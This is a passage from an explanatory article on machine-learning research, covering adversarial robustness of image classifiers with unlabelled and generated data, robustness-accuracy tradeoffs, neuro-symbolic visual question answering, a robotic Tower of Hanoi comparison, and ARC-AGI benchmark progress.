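The noise in the weights does little harm to ordinary accuracy because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The attack uses the size of every weight, so there the noise adds up. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the attack starts to fail once n exceeds roughly 0.64·ε²σ². Four examples are not many, but σ² grows with √d. If d were 100 times larger, the learner would need about ten times as many examples to resist the attack, while one would still be enough for ordinary accuracy.

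Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robust accuracy, and that no learning method can achieve it with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. To prove the lower bound, they assume that μ is random. After only a few examples, the best estimate of μ is then so close to zero in every entry that the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from examples of class 1 and add it to those of class −1. This makes the two classes look identical to anyone with the same training data.

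This depends on the kind of data. In another model, every number is 1 or −1. Rounding to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. Rounding helped with handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Labels from another classifier

In the Gaussian example, the extra examples serve to average out noise, which hardly requires correct labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used this to replace most of the labelled examples with unlabelled ones. Their method is a form of self-training:

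1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on both sets of images with a loss that rewards robustness.

Suppose the ordinary classifier labels 90% of the examples correctly. If we multiply each example by its pseudo-label and take the average, we get 0.9μ − 0.1μ = 0.8μ, plus noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Multiplying all the weights by 0.8 does not change any of the classifier's answers, so the mistakes only increase the number of examples needed, by a factor of about 1.6. Carmon and colleagues prove that, in this model, the number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy is also enough for robust accuracy, given enough unlabelled examples.

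For networks, they used a loss from an earlier method called TRADES:

loss = −ln p(y | x) + β · max KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the network's probabilities change when x becomes x′, and β sets the weight of this term. Only the logarithm needs a label, so the divergence can be calculated for any image by comparing the network's outputs for x and x′.

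The researchers added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected.

| Training | Accuracy, altered images | Accuracy, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, labelled images | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES, labelled images | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Robust self-training, with unlabelled images | 62.5% | 89.7% |
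| Ordinary self-training, with unlabelled images | 0% | 96.4% |

Carmon and colleagues attribute the seven-point gain over TRADES to the unlabelled images. The last row shows that these images do not make a network robust unless training also includes attacks.

They tested how much correct labels matter on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with 531,000 extra images whose labels they could hide. Against a weaker attack (4/255), the extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and to 86.4% with the real labels.

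On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 8,000 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled images beat one trained on all 50,000 labels. This probably overstates how many labels unlabelled images can replace, because the classifier that picked the 500,000 images out of 80 million had already learned to recognise CIFAR-10's classes.

A parallel study, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019), avoids this problem by hiding most of CIFAR-10's own labels. With 4,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 images without labels raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%, so the images gave about 94% as much improvement without labels as with them.

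CIFAR-10 is unusually tidy, however, because people had removed drawings and pictures with several objects, which is also manual work. When Uesato and colleagues took the 32,000 images from the web collection instead, robust accuracy was 48.6%. In a larger experiment, going from 200,000 web images to 500,000 lowered robust accuracy from 62.2% to 58.0%, which they attribute to more images from outside the ten classes. Carmon's 500,000 images helped, perhaps because the classifier that selected them had an eleventh class for images outside the ten.

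These percentages also depend on the attack. The best network from Uesato and colleagues scored 63.7% against a common attack and 56.3% against a stronger one, and a still stronger one might lower the score further. Carmon and colleagues therefore tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. With high statistical confidence, this method can guarantee that no attack up to a certain size will change the answer. Self-training raised the guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%, but only for changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

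### Generated images and the human limit

Later researchers replaced most of the collected images with images from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. They usually report accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used generated images to reach 73.71% on CIFAR-10. A network they trained only on generated images scored 71.7%.

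*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) raised the score to 74.97% by training a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The transformer scored 95.76% on unaltered images. Training took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, based on the reported speed. *MeanSparse* (2024) adjusts Bartoldson's network after training and reports an increase from 76.36% to 78.21%. It reports this result against a single attack, so we can't compare it with the AutoAttack scores.

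More recent work uses the diffusion model's internal features. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them alongside the model's images, which raised a smaller network's score from 67.31% to 67.86%. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) builds classifiers on such features without adversarial training. One reached 56%, but these classifiers classified only 71–82% of unaltered images correctly.

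The researchers got the highest scores by training on the whole labelled CIFAR-10 training set as well as a very large number of extra images, so they did not use fewer labels. The scores show how much extra images can improve robustness when labels are not scarce.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more images and larger networks could take this. They trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted curves of the form

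loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. However large N and D become, the loss does not fall below E. With perfect generated images, they estimate that this corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images their best network had misclassified. On average, they classified 64% of these images correctly. If they had also classified all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels, because some showed nothing recognisable and others now looked like another class. Without these 727, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%.

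The sample is very small, just three people who work on the project, and the assumption about the other images is generous. But the team publishes examples that readers can try for themselves, and these are convincing evidence that the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows. A score of 100% on this test would therefore not be a sensible goal.

Reaching the human level by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. That is hundreds of millions of times more than their best network needed, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation. It is still a good reason to look for better methods instead of generating more images.

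### Gradients that people can read

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported that an ordinary network's gradient map usually looks like noise, while a robustly trained network's map tends to follow the outlines and parts of the object.

The Gaussian example suggests a reason. The gradient of w·x with respect to x is w, so the weights are also the gradient map. If μ were a picture, the weights learned from one example would be that picture plus noise five times as strong. The cosine of the angle between w and μ would be about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 examples, it would be about 0.9, and a person could probably recognise the picture. The attacker exploits the same noise that makes the map unreadable. Adversarial training penalises this noise because each unnecessary weight gives the attacker another way to change the score.

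Real networks may differ from this example because patterns that look like noise can be useful. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. They altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. If they are right, a noisy map can accurately show what an ordinary network uses, and a tidier map of the same network would be misleading.

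Some evidence suggests that the robust network is easier to understand and doesn't merely produce a better-looking map. For 39% of the 727 images that no longer fitted their labels, Bartoldson's network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer. The team also cites an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which attacks fooled people more easily when they were designed against a robust network. A change that affects the network's answer therefore often affects a person's answer too, which would be unlikely if only the maps had changed.

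This is a similarity in what the network responds to, and it does not explain how the network gets from pixels to an answer. A readable map can also make people too confident, as the edge-tracing saliency maps could. Robust training seems most useful here for developers who want to find which parts of an image matter, since they would have less noise to look through.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

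Tsipras and colleagues also argued that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict, however much data is available. In an example like theirs, one sturdy cue is 1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak cues, each with an average of 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak cues gives almost perfect accuracy, because the total is about 500 or −500 with a standard deviation of 100. But an attacker who can change each cue by 0.1 can reverse the total, making the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the sturdy cue is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Without an attack, it is about ten percentage points less accurate than the classifier that uses the weak cues, and more training examples would not close that gap.

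Schmidt's model has no such conflict, because the weights μ are best for both purposes and the learner only needs enough examples to find them. The dispute is therefore partly about which model is more like real photographs.

The experiments suggest that a lack of data caused much of the original loss in accuracy. In Carmon's table, unlabelled images improved both standard and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied the share of generated images in training.

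| Share of generated images | Accuracy, altered images | Accuracy, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| Half | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 94.4% |

Robust networks are still somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, compared with 95.76% for Wu's most robust network, so the robust network makes many times more mistakes on these images. Wu and colleagues also found that raising β from 2 to 3 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 94.4% and raised the AutoAttack score by only 0.1 points. Giving up accuracy for robustness could be a poor trade for an application that nobody is likely to attack.

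### Small changes to pixels and new hospitals

Resistance to these attacks also only weakly predicts whether a classifier will be reliable in a new place. Adversarial training covers every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, but many harmless changes are much larger. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a value at the border between black and white by 255/255, about 32 times the limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that leading models remain vulnerable to such shifts and to rotations. An X-ray with inverted colours, like those from Mount Sinai's emergency department, differs even more from the normal version.

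Robust training could even favour a shortcut. The metal token on a chest X-ray is much brighter than its surroundings, so an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 cannot remove it, while a faint shadow in the lung is easier to hide. A network trained to ignore features that small changes can alter might therefore rely more on the token and less on the shadow. A developer who looked at its gradient map would perhaps see the token clearly, but could not detect the problem from the network's robust accuracy at the original hospital.

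Self-training has a related weakness, because the new network is trained on labels that include the old one's mistakes. Random mistakes average out, as in the Gaussian example, but systematic ones do not. When Uesato and colleagues used pseudo-labels from weaker classifiers in ordinary training, accuracy fell by about 0.78 percentage points for each extra percentage point of label error. If a pneumonia classifier relies on the token, its pseudo-labels will reflect that, and training on half a million more X-rays labelled this way would reinforce that reliance.

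Carmon and colleagues suggest that self-training might also help with distribution shift, since other researchers already use it to adapt classifiers with unlabelled images from a new source. For X-rays, that source would be the new hospital. This could work if the old classifier labels most of the new images correctly, but a developer would need some labelled X-rays from that hospital to check that.

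## Visual questions answered by explicit programs

Concept bottlenecks needed extra labels to make a network's answers easier to check, and RETFound, which needed fewer labels, was still opaque. Neuro-symbolic methods try to offer both benefits by using a neural network to recognise things and an explicit program to reason about them. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) built such a system to answer questions about pictures. They report that its reasoning is readable, that it learns from less data, and that it handles new combinations of familiar things.

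Most of their tests use CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each scene comes with questions such as "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?"

### One question, step by step

The system first detects the objects in the scene and turns each one into a list of features. A second network, the parser, translates the question into a program:

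Query(Color, Filter(Cube, Relate(Right, Filter(Red matte, Scene))))

An executor then runs the program from the inside out. To decide whether an object is red, it extracts the object's colour features with a small learned function and measures their cosine similarity s to a learned list of numbers for "red". The probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − γ)/τ))

where γ and τ are constants. With γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, for example, a similarity of 0.55 gives a probability of 0.97, and a similarity of −0.2 gives 0.02.

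Suppose the scene has four objects. The table shows an invented probability for each object that it belongs to the set the program has selected so far.

| Step | Red matte sphere | Blue cube | Green cube | Grey cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter(Red matte) | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Relate(Right) | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Filter(Cube) | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

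Relate finds the objects to the right of the sphere, and the second Filter keeps only the cubes among them. Query then reads the colour of the remaining object and returns "blue".

A person can use these steps to locate a mistake. In one failed example, the program looked for a blue metal cylinder and stopped because it found none. The cylinder's features showed that the system had mistaken metal for rubber. In another example, on a real photograph, the system picked out a dish instead of a cake but still gave the right answer, so the mistake would not lower its accuracy score.

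The system runs the program to get its answer, so the program cannot differ from the system's reasoning the way a post-hoc explanation can. But it shows only that the system classified the cylinder as rubber, not why, because the networks that recognise materials and shapes are still black boxes, like the network that predicts concepts in a concept bottleneck model.

### What the system learns from

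The executor's steps are arithmetic on probabilities, so back-propagation can trace an error in the answer back to the object features. The parser chooses between separate operations, so Mao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the program gave the right answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong program can earn this reward by luck, for example when "the red thing left of the sphere" and "the red thing left of the cube" are the same object in one scene. Over many scenes, the wrong program fails more often than the right one.

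This training needs no example programs and no labels for the objects' colours or shapes. TbD, a competing method that also runs explicit programs, learned from 700,000 example programs.

The Concept Learner did have other help. The researchers trained its object detector on 4,000 generated images with a box around each object. They also wrote rules by hand to find the words that name concepts, such as "red" or "shape", and arranged the training into lessons, beginning with short questions about scenes of up to three objects. Without the gradual increase in the number of objects, the system recognised concepts about as well as random guessing would. The researchers sorted the questions by the number of nested steps in each question's program. That number is easy to get in CLEVR, where software generated every question, but somebody would have to estimate it for questions that people ask.

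### Accuracy with fewer images

| System | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |

MAC is an end-to-end network that needs no programs. When trained on all the data, it was almost as accurate as the Concept Learner, so programs helped mainly when training images were scarce.

The gap of over 30 points probably exaggerates the Concept Learner's advantage over MAC. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports 85.5% for MAC with a tenth of the data. That test sampled 70,000 of CLEVR's 700,000 questions, whereas Mao and colleagues sampled images. With about ten questions per image, a random tenth of the questions would cover about 65% of the images, or 45,000. The Concept Learner used 5,000 images with 20 questions each, so it learned from far fewer images than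 MAC did in that test, but from more answers (100,000 compared with 70,000). *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) puts the lead over other systems at 14%, which fits MAC's own result better than the 2019 table does.

### New combinations

In one test, the researchers trained the systems on scenes with fewer than six objects and on short questions, then tested them on scenes and questions of every size. The Concept Learner scored 98.8%, compared with 91.9% for TbD. But both systems used parsers already trained on the full range of questions. The test shows that the Concept Learner can run longer programs on larger scenes, but it doesn't show whether the system can translate questions longer than those its parser was trained on.

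Another test changed which colours went with which shapes. In the training scenes, cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. The test scenes swapped the two sets of colours. When the system learned its concepts directly from the training scenes, it took a shortcut and used colour to recognise shape. Reading the program would not have revealed the problem, because it would still have contained "Filter(Cube)".

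Mao and colleagues avoided the shortcut by training the colour and shape functions beforehand and then freezing them. Accuracy on the reversed scenes was then 98.9%. This shows that separate functions for colour and shape work on new combinations once the system has them, but not that the system can learn them from data in which colour and shape always go together.

The system also learned a new colour, purple, from 100 images. It then correctly answered 93.9% of questions about scenes with purple objects, 6.1 percentage points more than TbD.

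### What the designers supplied

Much of the saving in data comes from the program language. Its 13 operations include counting, comparing numbers and finding objects of the same colour. MAC has to learn to count from examples, but the Concept Learner only has to add up probabilities. In the last row of the scene table, the probabilities add up to 1.01, so the answer to "How many cubes are right of the red matte object?" is one.

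The language also fits the test unusually well, because CLEVR's questions come from programs that use the same kinds of operation. For scenes from the game Minecraft, the researchers had to add two operations, including one that finds the closest object. The designers' knowledge replaced some training data, which is worthwhile if they know in advance which operations the questions will require.

On photographs, the Concept Learner did about as well as ordinary networks. When choosing among 18 possible answers to questions people had asked about the images, it was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 46.2% for MAC and 43.9% for a simple network. All three learned from 63,509 images, so the experiment did not test whether the Concept Learner needs less data outside CLEVR. People could still read the system's steps, but it relied on a pretrained grammar parser to produce the programs.

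Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu acknowledge that many neuro-symbolic systems depend on a predefined language. One remedy is to have a large language model write the programs and name new concepts as questions require them. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) builds programs directly from natural images, without a detector made for one kind of scene. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses GQA, a collection of questions about more than 100,000 photographs. The system's logic rules always give the right answer if the question and image have been interpreted correctly, so the remaining errors come from the language and vision components. The vision component uses CLIP, as label-free concept bottlenecks do. These systems need less design work for each new subject, but they depend on models pretrained on huge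 collections of images and text.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots. It compares a neuro-symbolic system with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In a simulator, a robot arm had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by moving a tower of blocks from one area to another, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. The puzzle takes at least seven moves with three blocks and 15 with four.

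The neuro-symbolic system, introduced in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), learns rules from demonstrations. The rule it learned for this puzzle allows the robot to move a block onto another object if nothing is on top of either and the other object is larger. A standard planning program uses the rule to find a sequence of moves, and small neural networks carry out each move.

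Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the VLA, an open model called π0. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received a correct instruction for each step.

| | Neuro-symbolic | VLA, one command | VLA, correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 300 | 300 |
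| Training time | 34 minutes | about 40 hours | about 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

Duggan and colleagues found that most of the VLA's failures with three blocks came from inaccurate movements, not from a wrong sequence, so planning explains less of that result than it may seem. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, seven moves in a row succeed 38% of the time, close to the VLA's 34%. With four blocks, the same calculation gives about 12%, but the VLA never succeeded. It seemed to repeat the three-block solution, which begins with a different move. The four-block result is better evidence for explicit rules, since the planner can work out a new sequence when the number of blocks changes.

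The comparison was uneven. The neuro-symbolic system had fewer demonstrations, and they showed only simple stacking, but they came with information about which arrangements could follow which, including labels that a person had assigned. It also had a separate detector to locate the blocks. The VLA had neither this information nor a detector. The researchers kept the VLA's default settings, one of which was meant for a different kind of movement data. They report that turning that setting off did not change the overall pattern, but they did not search for the best settings, so a tuned VLA might have done better, as in the optimizer comparisons. Three of the four researchers had also helped develop the neuro-symbolic system.

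The version with correct instructions, which served as a baseline, did worse than the version with one command, even on single moves. This is puzzling because π0's developers had found that breaking a task into steps helped. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the varied commands made the baseline's movements less precise, but they did not test this.

The energy figures leave out π0's original training, so they understate the energy used to train the VLA. But developers can reuse that training for many tasks, while the neuro-symbolic system in this test could only move blocks. Better settings probably wouldn't close an 80-fold gap in training energy, but the result comes from one VLA and one simulated puzzle with exact rules. Tufts University describes the winning system as a neuro-symbolic VLA in *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, though it contains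 no VLA.

General models can also do some of the planning. Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for plans based on images of the puzzle, and 84% were optimal while the rest were invalid. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that general models used an explicit record of the objects and their positions to complete a robotic Tower of Hanoi in multiple trials. This suggests that a robot may need some structure, but not necessarily rules learned for one puzzle.

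Other recent systems limit how much the symbolic part has to cover. In *NS-VLA* (2026), the symbolic part handles only the structure of the plan, and neural networks do the rest. If its grammar cannot break an instruction into steps, the robot runs the underlying VLA alone. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, combined with a symbolic planner, substantially outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images.

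### Built-in structure against scale

The best-known argument against this approach is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation eventually win by a large margin. Building in human knowledge helps when computation is fixed, but computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton specifically advises against building in simple ideas about space and objects, which is what the Concept Learner does.

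The ARC-AGI benchmarks test this argument. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes puzzles that require only elementary knowledge and can't be memorised in advance. The puzzles seem well suited to explicit programs, since each rule is a short procedure. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the second version, compared with 30 seconds for the first.

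General models have improved quickly on this series. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on that version in testing by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks. When the third version, which uses interactive tasks, came out in March 2026, the best general model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24.03%, but the rules limited computing power, so that score is a poor guide to what the largest models can do.

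This supports Sutton's prediction about performance, but it is much weaker evidence about how much data a method needs. A model sees only a few examples of each puzzle, but the score does not account for the enormous amount of other material it has already learned from. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* also notes that most puzzles in the first version need only one or two reasoning steps and are vulnerable to brute-force search. A system with enough computing power could therefore solve many of them without learning efficiently.

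The scores also do not measure readability, because a correct grid gets the same score whether or not anyone can follow how the model found it. A developer who needs to check the reasoning could ask a general model to write a program, then run it to get the answer. This would replace a hand-made language with what the general model has learned, and a person could read each step. The developer would still have to test whether the network that recognises a "cube" is responding to its shape or its colour.
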